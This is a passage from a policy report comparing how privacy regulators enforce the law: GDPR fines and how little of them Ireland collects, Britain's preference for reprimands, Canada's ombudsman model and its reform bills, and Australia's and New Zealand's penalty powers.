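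The board has overruled Belgium's regulator as well as Ireland's. In a decision published in July 2026, it overturned the Belgian authority's refusal to hear a complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, the authority had dismissed the complaint because noyb, rather than the person it represented, was plainly driving it.

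The system was meant to spare companies from dealing with 27 regulators. It also means that a large company is regulated by a country whose economy benefits from hosting it, which is the usual explanation for Irish caution. The overruling procedure is a reasonable safeguard, but it is slow and gives the company a second decision to challenge in court.

### How often authorities fine, and how long they take

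noyb divided the number of fines by the number of cases in official EU statistics for 2018 to 2023, counting both complaints and investigations that the authorities started themselves. Only 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria with 4.19%. Ireland's was 0.26%, France's 0.10% and the Netherlands' 0.03%.

These rates need careful reading because a low rate can go with large penalties for a few companies. France fined only one case in a thousand but has the second-highest total in fines in Europe. Many complaints are also mistaken, or end when the company answers the person who complained. noyb compares Spain's 378 privacy fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of the country that year. Cameras prove speeding automatically, so the comparison is unfair for a dispute over advertising. It is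 fairer when a company ignores a person's request for their data, which takes little more than a letter and a date to prove.

Most authorities still settle most disputes as an ombudsman would. *5 years GDPR crisis* found that 64% of the 159 measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were reprimands, which are formal criticisms that require no payment. In Ireland, 83% of cross-border complaints ended in an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*, although the board's guidelines advise against such settlements for repeat offenders. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict many settlements and few fines, but also that companies that reoffend move up to harsher penalties. Campaigners object that the largest companies kept returning to the bottom of the pyramid.

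In 2025 the DPC received 16,160 new cases and finished four large inquiries, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The inquiries behind the ten largest Irish fines took just under four years on average from start to decision.

| Company and subject | Fine | Inquiry opened | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: transfers to the United States | €1.2bn | August 2020 | May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
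| TikTok: transfers to China | €530m | September 2021 | April 2025 | 3 years 7 months |
| Instagram: children's data | €405m | September 2020 | September 2022 | 2 years |
| Google: location data | €403m | February 2020 | September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Facebook and Instagram: advertising | €390m | May 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| TikTok: children's data | €345m | September 2021 | September 2023 | 2 years |
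| LinkedIn: advertising | €310m | August 2018 | October 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| Facebook: data copied from user profiles | €265m | April 2021 | November 2022 | 1 year 7 months |
| Facebook: 2018 security breach | €251m | October 2018 | December 2024 | 6 years 2 months |
| WhatsApp: clarity to users | €225m | December 2018 | August 2021 | 2 years 8 months |

Small cases are not necessarily quicker. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine on MTCH, which operates the dating app Tinder, over how the company handled users' requests for their data. The inquiry had begun in January 2020.

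### Half a percent collected

A company does not have to pay a fine from the DPC until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the DPC applies to Ireland's Circuit Court for confirmation and then sends a notice requiring payment within 28 days. The money goes to the Irish government. If the company does appeal, the DPC cannot collect the fine until the appeal ends.

By April 2026 the DPC had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion it had imposed in fines, or 0.5%. Of the money collected, €17 million came from a 2022 fine on Facebook. Technology companies had paid only two of their 13 fines, the Facebook fine and a €450,000 fine on Twitter, and were appealing against the other 11. Other organisations had paid 19 of their 22 fines.

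The size of the fine explains much of this difference. A credit union that owes €5,000 would spend more on lawyers than it could save. For a company that owes €405 million, delaying payment by a year is worth about €37 million at the 10% discount rate used in the deterrence condition. The companies appealing their fines owed €4.02 billion in total, so each year of delay was worth about €365 million to them, unless interest is eventually added. An appeal can therefore save a company more than it costs, even if the company expects to lose.

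These appeals move slowly. LinkedIn was fined in October 2024, and by 2026 Ireland's Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues, before any ruling on the fine itself, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). WhatsApp spent more than four years on the question of whether it could challenge the European board's decision at all. A lower EU court ruled in 2022 that it could not. The Court of Justice of the EU has since ruled that it can, and the case has returned to the lower court for a ruling on the merits (*The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021*, 2026).

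More appeals are beginning. Google challenged its €403 million fine in November 2026 (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026), and MTCH challenged its €11 million fine a week later (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026). The Google fine covers conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. If Google loses and pays in 2030, the fine, discounted to its 2019 value, will amount to about €141 million.

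Companies sometimes get large fines overturned. A Luxembourg court upheld Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2025, but the fine was later annulled. RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reported in August that the CNPD, Luxembourg's privacy regulator, was preparing a new decision with the other EU authorities. Without Amazon's fine, Luxembourg's total fines since 2018 fall from about €746.6 million to roughly €560,000, and Europe's total falls by a tenth.

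Slow collection is more an Irish problem than a flaw in the GDPR. The CNIL fined Google €50 million in January 2019, when Google had no lead authority because its Irish office did not yet control the relevant decisions. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine 17 months later. In 2025 Germany's federal authority fined Vodafone €45 million, partly because weak checks on callers could have let fraudsters take over phone numbers. Vodafone paid in full without contesting the fine, so Germany collected more from that one case than Ireland had in eight years.

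Fines are harder to enforce against a company with no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, has received fines from several European authorities, including €30.5 million from the Dutch in 2024. DLA Piper notes that Clearview's lack of a presence in the EU makes enforcement difficult. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company's managers in Austria. British regulators also pursued individuals over nuisance calls after finding that companies could disappear.

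### What companies changed

The fourth test is whether conduct changes, and the evidence for that is thin. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would persuade its decision-makers to comply more, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. These are opinions about what a company would do, and they come from people whose advice carries more weight when fines are frequent.

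The best measurement of companies' conduct concerns the GDPR as a whole. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15%. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, but it persisted for advertising, the category that regulators were examining most closely. This pattern is consistent with companies taking the threat of punishment seriously at first, then discounting it where regulators did not follow up. The evidence is indirect, because hardly any authority had imposed a large fine by then, and advertising suppliers may have been the easiest to drop.

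Individual cases show how hard it is to tell whether a fine changed a company's practices. Google says that the location policies behind its 2026 fine were "historical" and that it had improved them from 2019 onwards, according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). If so, the changes began before the DPC opened its inquiry but after the first complaints, which go back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Pressure from consumer groups and the prospect of an inquiry may well have prompted the changes, but a fine imposed seven years later cannot have. The DPC has also given Google six months to bring its processing into line with the law, according to Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*.

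The €1.2 billion decision against Meta also ordered the company to suspend data transfers to the United States within five months. This was potentially worse than the fine, because Meta processes its users' data there. But on 10 July 2023, less than two months after the decision, the European Commission approved a new agreement that made such transfers lawful again, so Meta never had to stop them. TikTok faces a similar order over transfers to China, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported in June that the DPC was reconsidering it.

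Meta did change its advertising business, but it took more than a fine. After the €390 million decision, Meta stopped claiming that its contract with users permitted personalised advertising and relied on a different legal justification, but the advertising continued much as before. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the main justifications Meta had used. Norway's authority then used an emergency procedure to ban the practice in Norway, and charged Meta 1 million kroner, about €90,000, for each day it disobeyed. The European board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area in late October. Within days, Meta announced that European users could either consent to the advertising or pay for a version without it.

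Norway's daily charge was tiny compared with Ireland's fine, but Meta could stop it only by changing the product. The Dutch threat against Google in 2014 worked the same way. The court ruling was probably as important, so these events don't prove that orders are better than fines. They also didn't settle what Meta may do. An April 2024 opinion from the board set a very high bar for "consent or pay", and an Austrian court later rejected a newspaper's version because readers had to accept every use of their data or none.

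A clearer case is the €2.7 million fine that the Dutch authority imposed in 2025 on Experian, a credit reference agency, for collecting data on many people without properly informing them. Some learned of it only when a company refused them credit or asked for a large deposit. Experian did not appeal, closed its Dutch credit-scoring business and promised to delete the database. The fine was small, and the authority had also imposed orders carrying penalties for non-compliance. Experian could leave the Dutch market at modest cost, but Meta could not do the same in Europe.

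### Why some authorities are stricter than others

The GDPR gives every data protection authority nearly the same powers, so differences between authorities must come from something else. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR* uses a survey, interviews and official statistics to compare 18 authorities, 17 national ones and Hamburg's. It does not cover the Irish or Luxembourg authorities.

The survey asked about two kinds of choice. Four questions concerned how widely an authority looks for breaches, such as whether it starts investigations without a complaint. Another four concerned how hard it punishes, such as whether it warns a company before fining it. Seven authorities, including the Dutch, Belgian and Hungarian ones, combined wide supervision with fairly tough sanctions. Five, including Britain's and Poland's, supervised widely but punished gently. Overall, about half scored medium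 or high on both measures. (The text gives 55% in one place and 45% in another.)

The authorities' actions were milder than their statements. Of the 15 authorities that supplied figures for 2019 and 2020, nine investigated a third of their complaints or fewer. In 11 of the 15, fines made up less than half of the measures that closed a case.

The study looks for causes using a method designed for small numbers of cases. It scores each authority between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs to a group. For technical expertise, an office with fewer than two specialists scores close to 0, one with six scores 0.5, and one with more than 12 scores close to 1. A program then searches for combinations of conditions that reliably occur together with an outcome. The conditions are expertise, whether the authority thought its resources were sufficient, how often the main newspapers mentioned data protection,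 and whether the authority's budget depended on the fines it collected. The method cannot prove causes or measure the size of an effect.

Capacity mattered most in whether regulators carried out their plans. France, Poland and Britain had enough money and experts and chose to supervise widely. Belgium, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia also chose to supervise widely, but they had too little money and too few experts and generally failed to do what they had planned. Press attention had no detectable link with strictness, and no factor in the model explained why some authorities chose to punish harder than others.

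The most striking link was between an authority's budget source and its use of fines. Bulgaria's authority described its approach as fairly soft, yet it investigated 74% of its complaints, and 77% of the measures it took were fines. Its budget depends on the fines it collects. One country is weak evidence, and the study lists Slovakia both among the authorities whose budgets depend on fines and among those whose budgets don't. But noyb's separate figures for 2018 to 2023 offer some support, since Slovakia and Bulgaria have the two highest rates of fining in Europe. If the link is real, the danger is that an authority that depends on fines has a reason to pursue easy cases against small firms that will pay, and to avoid a company that will spend five years in court.

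noyb doubts that money is the main problem. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines, and in 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. Budgets have to be set against workload, however, and the study found that the Dutch and Romanian offices had two to three times the burden of complaints per employee of the others. More money may be necessary without being enough, particularly for an office whose leaders would rather not litigate.

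### Britain prefers reprimands

Britain kept the GDPR's rules, including the 4% maximum, in national law after it left the EU. From May 2018 to the end of 2024 the ICO issued about £65 million in fines for data protection breaches. In 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million and Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million, which took the total past £80 million. That is a little over 1% of the €7.1 billion in fines across Europe.

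The comparison makes Britain look more lenient than it was. Excluding France, with its cookie fines, and the four companies that Ireland and Luxembourg supervise, the other countries' fines total about €1.2 billion, an average of roughly €40 million per country. Britain's total is about twice that average, although its economy is also much larger than most of theirs.

British fines also tend to shrink between the proposal and the decision, while the largest Irish ones have grown. In 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel group Marriott £99 million for security breaches, but in 2020 it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million. It first proposed a £45 million fine for Capita. The final fine, worth about €16 million, was part of a settlement in which Capita admitted the breach and agreed not to appeal. That amount is close to the total Ireland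 had collected in fines by then.

The ICO has mostly given up large fines for public bodies. In June 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial in which the office would normally publish a reprimand and would fine only in the worst cases. He argued that a fine on a hospital comes out of its budget for patients, so it may harm the victims of the breach again, and that it does not affect shareholders or directors as a fine on a company would. When the Northern Ireland police accidentally published the names of all their staff, a serious danger for officers there, the ICO fined them £750,000 instead of the £5.6 million it would otherwise have imposed. Edwards kept the policy after the trial.

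He has similarly argued that the number and size of fines on large technology companies are a poor measure of a regulator's impact, and that heavy fines would tie his office up in litigation for years. Ireland's record supports the second point. As an example of a result without a fine, DLA Piper notes that the ICO welcomed Meta's offer of a paid, ad-free version to British users at close to half the EU's starting price.

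Some Irish evidence also supports his view of public bodies. Ireland does fine them, up to €1 million, and they usually pay. Its Health Service Executive paid €65,000 after a 2020 decision. In August 2026 the DPC fined it another €645,000 after intruders had filmed patients' files in disused psychiatric hospitals. The DPC treated earlier breaches "of a similar nature" as an aggravating factor, so the first fine evidently had not fixed the problem. That fine was also trivial for a body that runs a national health service, so critics could equally say it was too small.

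The critics' main reply is that a reprimand changes nothing for an organisation that does not mind the publicity. Reprimands are the classic ombudsman's tool, but the ICO already has the power to fine. The critics' best example is the Ministry of Defence. In 2023 the ICO fined the ministry £350,000 for emails that exposed 265 Afghans trying to escape the Taliban. A far larger leak, of details about almost 19,000 Afghan applicants, became public in July 2025, and the ICO decided not to investigate it formally. That November more than 70 academics, lawyers and campaign groups asked a parliamentary committee to examine what they called a collapse in the ICO's enforcement.

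The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which raised the cap on spam fines, also replaces the single Information Commissioner with an Information Commission, run by a board with a chair and a chief executive. A policy like the public sector trial would then depend less on one person's view. Ireland has taken a similar step, and its DPC has had all three of its members since September 2025. Neither change gives either regulator a faster route through the courts.

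### Faster procedures and looser rules

In November 2025 the EU responded to the delays by adopting a regulation on procedure, which applies from April 2027. It sets common rules on which complaints an authority must accept and when the parties may comment. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce its draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months and would have met the longer limit, but several of the ten largest Irish cases would have missed it. The deadlines cover only the regulators' part of the process, so the regulation will not speed up payment once a fine reaches the Irish courts.

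Meanwhile, the European Commission wants to loosen the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, would require companies to report a data breach only if it posed a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72. DLA Piper expects this to reduce the workload of authorities, which now receive an average of 443 breach reports a day across Europe. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI models on such data. noyb and other critics call it a "death by a thousand cuts", and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to drop the new definition. Parliament and the national governments must both agree to the proposal, and DLA Piper expected them to change it.

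The Omnibus would keep the maximum fine unchanged but narrow the range of conduct that can be fined. This matters most for cases about new uses of data. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into the social network X over its use of Europeans' data to train generative AI (Data Protection Commission, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). The inquiry predates the new deadlines. At the average pace of the ten largest Irish cases, it would produce a decision in early 2029, which could then be appealed.

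## 1983 to 2026: Canada, Australia and New Zealand keep the ombudsman model longer

The GDPR gave nearly every privacy office in the EU the power to fine, including those whose own parliaments had never granted it. No outside law forced the same change on Canada, Australia or New Zealand. All three countries set up privacy commissioners between 1983 and the early 1990s to investigate complaints and recommend remedies. Australia's commissioner has been able to ask a court for penalties since 2014, and New Zealand's gained a modest power to give orders in 2020. Canada's federal commissioner still has neither power after 43 years.

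### Findings, recommendations and the Federal Court

Canada's Privacy Act took effect in July 1983 and covers only the federal government. People can ask to see the files that departments hold on them and complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who investigates and reports. The Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, approved by both houses and answerable to them, not to a minister. If a department refuses to show someone their file, the dispute can go to the Federal Court. Most other complaints end with a recommendation.

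In 2000 Parliament extended the office's work to business through the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). It applied to banks, airlines and telephone companies from 2001 and to most other firms from 2004. A case under it goes like this:

1. Someone complains, or the Commissioner opens a case himself. He can summon witnesses and demand documents.
2. He reports his findings, normally within a year, and recommends changes.
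3. The company decides whether to accept them.
4. If it refuses, the complainant or the Commissioner can apply to the Federal Court. The judge hears the matter from the beginning and owes the Commissioner's findings no deference. The court can order the company to change its practices and pay damages, but it cannot fine the company.

Damages are usually small. In 2013 the court awarded C$20,000 against Bell TV for checking a customer's credit without his consent, and that was one of the larger awards.

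Amendments passed in 2015 let the Commissioner sign compliance agreements with companies and ask the court to enforce them. They also made it a crime, from 2018, to knowingly conceal a serious data breach, punishable by a fine of up to C$100,000. Companies cannot be prosecuted for misusing personal data, even routinely.

### Second thoughts about the model

In April 2009, nine years after PIPEDA became law, the Commissioner's office commissioned the study that found that the ombudsman model worked better with large firms than with small ones. In that study, *Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman*, Houle and Sossin (2010) thought the model had suited the early years, when many people feared that privacy rules would hurt commerce. But they judged compliance still too low and recommended a limited set of new powers, including at least fines, aimed mainly at the smaller firms. They advised against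 letting the office order a company to stop an activity. Opponents of stronger powers had warned of more litigation and more hostile relations with business, but Houle and Sossin thought, from what they had seen in the provinces, that those risks "may be overstated".

Their evidence was limited to interviews, the provincial example and earlier surveys that found widespread non-compliance. The office had never set a target for compliance, so nobody could say how far short it fell. They recommended that it start setting targets.

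They also wrote that the ombudsman institution "is not a bottomless receptacle", and that if Parliament wanted to coerce companies, it might do better to create another kind of agency, as it usually had for regulating commerce. They had doubts about this option too, because such agencies normally oversee one kind of activity, and a privacy law covers every industry. The government proposed much the same thing sixteen years later.

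Their advice about whom to fine has held up less well. The refusals that have embarrassed the office since then came from companies that were neither small nor unaware of the law. Facebook rejected its recommendations in 2019, the facial recognition company Clearview AI did so in 2021, and Google declined in 2025 to remove certain articles from searches for a person's name.

Several people who had favoured the ombudsman model changed their minds. Jennifer Stoddart defended it as Commissioner in 2005, but in 2013, near the end of her term, she published a paper asking Parliament for stronger enforcement powers, with orders and fines among the options. Her successor, Daniel Therrien, asked for both in 2017, and a House of Commons committee agreed in February 2018. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria who has studied privacy offices since the 1980s, also went from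 supporting the ombudsman model to favouring order-making power.

### Bell gives way and Facebook refuses

In November 2013 Bell, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, began tracking the websites its mobile customers visited, the apps they used, the television they watched and the calls they made. It combined this data with account details to sell targeted advertising, and included customers unless they opted out. About 170 people complained. In April 2015 the Commissioner found that Bell needed customers' express consent. Bell accepted some of his recommendations but refused to seek that consent, so he published the finding, named the company and said he would consider going to court. About a week later Bell withdrew the programme and promised to delete the profiles.

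This is the best Canadian evidence for the ombudsman's method, since Bell gave up a source of revenue without an order or a fine. But Bell also had millions of Canadian customers who could leave, answered to a telecommunications regulator with real powers, and faced a possible class action. Bad publicity could cost it money because it depended on Canadians for nearly all its business.

The Facebook quiz app that supplied Cambridge Analytica with data launched in November 2013. Only 272 Canadians installed it, but it also collected information about their friends. Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000 Canadians, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa. In April 2019 the federal Commissioner and his counterpart in British Columbia found that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent or protected its users'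 information. Facebook disputed the findings and refused to carry out their recommendations.

The Commissioner applied to the Federal Court in February 2020 and lost three years later. The case began afresh in court, so he had to prove it again, and the judge held that he had not brought enough evidence about what users understood or what Facebook could have done differently. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in September 2024. EverythingGP's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case* (2025) reports that the appeal judges compared the length of Facebook's privacy policy to an Alice Munro short story and said the company had invited millions of apps onto its platform without supervising them adequately.

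Even this victory changed nothing immediately, because the appeal court left the two sides to try to agree on a remedy. National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants* reports that Philippe Dufresne, who became Commissioner in 2022, expected Facebook to come to him with proposals for complying. Facebook instead went to the Supreme Court, which heard the case on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment. *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (Swift, 2026) reports that, during about three hours of argument, the judges pressed Facebook's lawyer on whether the company's policies had let Canadians give meaningful consent.

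More than 12 years separate the app's launch from that hearing, and the Commissioner could win at most a declaration that Facebook broke the law and an order to change its practices. F is zero in the deterrence condition, so neither the chance of losing nor the length of the delay affects deterrence. Facebook has paid over the same affair in Britain and the United States. It also paid in Canada, in a May 2020 settlement with the Competition Bureau, which polices misleading advertising. That settlement included a C$9 million penalty over Facebook's privacy claims. Canada's telecommunications regulator can fine a company up to C$10 million for unwanted marketing emails. Canada had therefore accepted penalties in related fields long before it offered any to its privacy office.

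### What the provinces can do with the same findings

Three provinces have their own privacy laws for business. In British Columbia and Alberta, the commissioners can issue binding orders but cannot impose fines. David Flaherty, the historian who had made the case for advisers, became British Columbia's first commissioner in 1993 and could issue orders to public bodies from the start. Quebec's commission can also issue orders, and since September 2023 it has been able to impose administrative fines of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Quebec's courts can impose fines of up to C$25 million or 4%.

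The Clearview AI case allows an unusually direct comparison of these powers. In February 2021 the federal Commissioner and the three provincial offices jointly found that Clearview's database of faces was illegal, and asked the company to stop collecting images of Canadians and delete those it had. Clearview refused. That December the three provinces ordered it to comply, but the federal office, which had made the same findings, had no power to issue an order.

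Clearview challenged the orders. A British Columbia court upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025, an Alberta judge found that province's order reasonable but held that part of its consent law restricted free expression too much. Clearview had left the Canadian market in 2020 and argued that it could not reliably tell which faces belonged to Canadians. The provinces therefore pass the first two tests for teeth, but it is hard to say whether they pass the third.

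The same four offices investigated how OpenAI developed ChatGPT and announced in May 2026 that the company had taken steps that better protect Canadians' information (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Because three of the four can issue orders, the result can't show what recommendations achieve alone.

In January 2026 Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after reports that people were using it to generate millions of sexualised deepfakes. By 11 June he had found that xAI and the social network X broke the law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). The investigation took five months, while each of the ten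 largest Irish inquiries took at least a year and a half. The companies introduced safeguards during the investigation and promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they had fully resolved the problem.

That is a respectable outcome for an office that can only recommend. But regulators in other countries were pursuing Grok at the same time, and some could impose heavy penalties, so the companies may have been responding mainly to them. The remedy was also incomplete, as Dufresne said users could still find such images on the platform, though fewer than before. He told reporters that the lack of fines and orders creates "a lack of incentive and in some cases maybe a disincentive" to comply, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

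### Three bills in six years

Canada's federal government has tried three times since 2020 to replace the business part of PIPEDA. The dates below come from the law firm Gowling WLG.

| Bill | Introduced | Who would impose administrative fines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-11 | 17 November 2020 | A new tribunal, on the Commissioner's recommendation | Died on 15 August 2021, when the government called an election |
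| C-27 | 16 June 2022 | A new tribunal, on the Commissioner's recommendation | Died on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session |
| C-36 | 15 June 2026 | A new commission | Before Parliament |

The maximum fines hardly changed across the three bills. All three proposed administrative fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher, and court fines of up to C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences. At 3%, Facebook's maximum administrative fine in 2019 would have been about US$1.7 billion.

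Neither of the first two bills came to a final vote. Minority governments introduced both and had to bargain for time and votes. C-27 also contained a separate law on artificial intelligence that took up much of the committee's attention. The fines depended on a tribunal, which added a step after the Commissioner had proved a breach. C-36 drops both the tribunal and the Commissioner.

### Taking business away from the Commissioner

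Under C-36 the Privacy Commissioner would still oversee the federal government but would no longer oversee the private sector. Businesses would answer to a five-member Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission appointed by Cabinet. A separate bill, C-34, would create the commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. Cabinet would name one member as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would lead a small division with the power to issue orders and impose fines.

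The government's main argument is that privacy and online safety overlap. The Government of Canada (2026) expects a single commission to apply the two laws more coherently, and gives age checks, synthetic content and children's safety as examples of subjects that fall under both. Officials briefing reporters gave the example of children's data, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026), because it raises questions about both privacy rights and platform design. The Grok case fits the argument well because it concerned both personal data and harmful images on a social network.

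The best-known critic is Michael Geist, who teaches law at the University of Ottawa. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), he objects first to the loss of independence, because a member selected by Cabinet would replace an officer confirmed by both houses. He also expects the commission to be overloaded, because the same five people would set age-verification rules, police harmful content and oversee how every bank, airline and shop in the country handles personal data. He knows of no comparable democracy that puts one body in charge of both online safety and privacy. Britain and Australia keep separate regulators that coordinate, and Australia's two signed an agreement in April 2026 to work together on age checks. Geist also asks whether the change might endanger the EU's recognition of Canadian privacy law, which lets companies send Europeans' data to Canada freely.

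Others have joined him. The campaign group OpenMedia objects that the new commission would report to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, whose job includes attracting investment. Law Bytes' *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner* calls the plan "unnecessarily risky policy". Loukidelis had order-making power himself as British Columbia's commissioner from 1999 to 2010.

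The independence argument is weaker than it sounds, because cabinet also appoints the members of the telecommunications regulator, which has fined companies under the anti-spam law. Parliament designed its own agents to hold the government to account, which is a different job from supervising companies. But Canada doesn't need a new body to get penalties, since the commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta are officers of their legislatures and still give binding orders. The overload objection seems stronger, because a complaint about an insurer could wait a long time if the commission's chair and most of its members are occupied with social media.

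In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Dufresne welcomed the stronger powers, noted that they would go to another body, and said he would give Parliament his views later.

Replacing the regulator also takes longer than arming it. Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, counts seven steps:

1. Parliament passes C-34, without which the privacy reform cannot start.
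2. Cabinet formally establishes the commission, which at that point has no members, staff or money.
3. Cabinet appoints members, and the commission hires staff and consults on its rules. It has 31 separate powers to make regulations.
4. Cabinet adds privacy to the commission's mandate.
5. Cabinet brings the new privacy law into force and repeals the old one. Only here does the Privacy Commissioner lose the private sector.
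6. Cabinet names the new privacy commissioner, and the division that can impose fines begins work.
7. The government writes the regulations that some of the new rights depend on, such as the right to move data between companies.

Geist expects no substantive reform before 2030. Officials said setting up the commission would take up to 18 months after royal assent, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. The two estimates are compatible because the officials were describing roughly the third step in Geist's sequence, while fines would become possible at the sixth, a little before the end. Geist points out that the law could briefly be in force with nobody designated to enforce it.

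C-36 made no progress over the summer of 2026. It was awaiting its second reading, with no debate held (Parliament of Canada, 2026, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*), and was in the same position two days before the House returned on 21 September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*). MPs were still taking evidence on C-34 on 1 December, when Dufresne appeared before them (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*). The Liberals now have a majority, which they lacked for both earlier bills, so C-36 is less likely to die the same way.

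### Australia's eleven years without a penalty

Australia passed its Privacy Act in 1988, and the first commissioner started work the next year. The Act covered federal agencies and, from December 2001, larger businesses. After investigating a complaint, the commissioner could declare that a company should stop a practice or pay compensation, but had to ask a court to enforce the declaration.

From March 2014 the commissioner could also ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty of up to A$1.7 million if a company had interfered with people's privacy seriously or repeatedly. The court imposed the first penalty in October 2025, more than 11 years later.

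Having to seek penalties in court can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it. Australia's communications regulator also had to go to the Federal Court for large spam penalties, and it won A$5.5 million in 2006, two and a half years after the spam law took effect.

Money and politics probably mattered more. In May 2014, two months after the new power took effect, the government announced that it would abolish the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which had absorbed the privacy commissioner in 2010. The Senate never passed the bill, but the office lost funding and staff, and for a while Timothy Pilgrim did the work of three commissioners. An office that expects to close is unlikely to start a lawsuit that could last five years. The maximum penalty of A$1.7 million was also small, since a large company could spend more than that on lawyers. The office continued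 to conciliate complaints and accept promises from companies, as it had since 1989.

The Australian regulator's first penalty suit, in March 2020, was against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. Facebook argued for three years that an Australian court had no authority over its American parent company, and appealed as far as the High Court. The two sides settled in December 2024. Facebook set up a A$50 million fund for affected users but admitted nothing and paid no penalty. Users did better from the settlement than they would have from a civil penalty, which goes to the government.

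Two data breaches then led to a change in the law, as the lost discs had in Britain. In September 2022 hackers took the data of about 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus, and in October others stole the records of 9.7 million people from the health insurer Medibank. By 13 December Australia's Parliament had raised the maximum penalty to A$50 million or three times the company's benefit from the violation, whichever is greater. If a court cannot work out the benefit, the second figure is 30% of the company's turnover during the violation.

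Australian Clinical Labs, rather than Optus or Medibank, was the company that finally paid. In February 2022 hackers entered the systems of a pathology business it had bought and took the records of some 223,000 people. The commissioner sued in November 2023, the company admitted breaking the law, and the court ordered it to pay A$5.8 million, about A$26 for each person affected. Of the total, A$4.2 million was for weak security and the rest was for being slow to assess the breach and report it.

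The court applied the old limits because the breach came before the increase. The breaches at Optus and Medibank, over which the commissioner has also sued, came before it too, so the higher penalties will never apply to the scandals that prompted them. In December 2024 Parliament added a smaller court penalty for breaches that are not serious, and modest fixed fines that the office can issue itself for minor ones. Ayres and Braithwaite would have recommended starting with these milder penalties. For ten years the commissioner could seek penalties only in serious cases, and hardly ever did.

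### New Zealand's NZ$10,000 fine

New Zealand's commissioner has supervised both government and business since the Privacy Act of 1993. Until 2020 the commissioner could investigate a complaint, try to settle it and refer it to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, which can award damages. These damages are sometimes heavy. In 2015 the tribunal ordered a credit union to pay NZ$168,000 to a former employee. She had iced a cake with an insult to the company and posted a picture of it where only her friends could see it. A manager obtained the picture, sent it to recruitment agencies and pressed her new employer to dismiss her.

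Larger companies could ignore the office. In 2018 the commissioner, John Edwards, found that Facebook had broken the law by refusing a man's request for information about himself. Facebook replied that New Zealand's law did not apply to it, and Edwards could only name the company publicly. In 2017 he had asked for the power to seek penalties of up to NZ$1 million.

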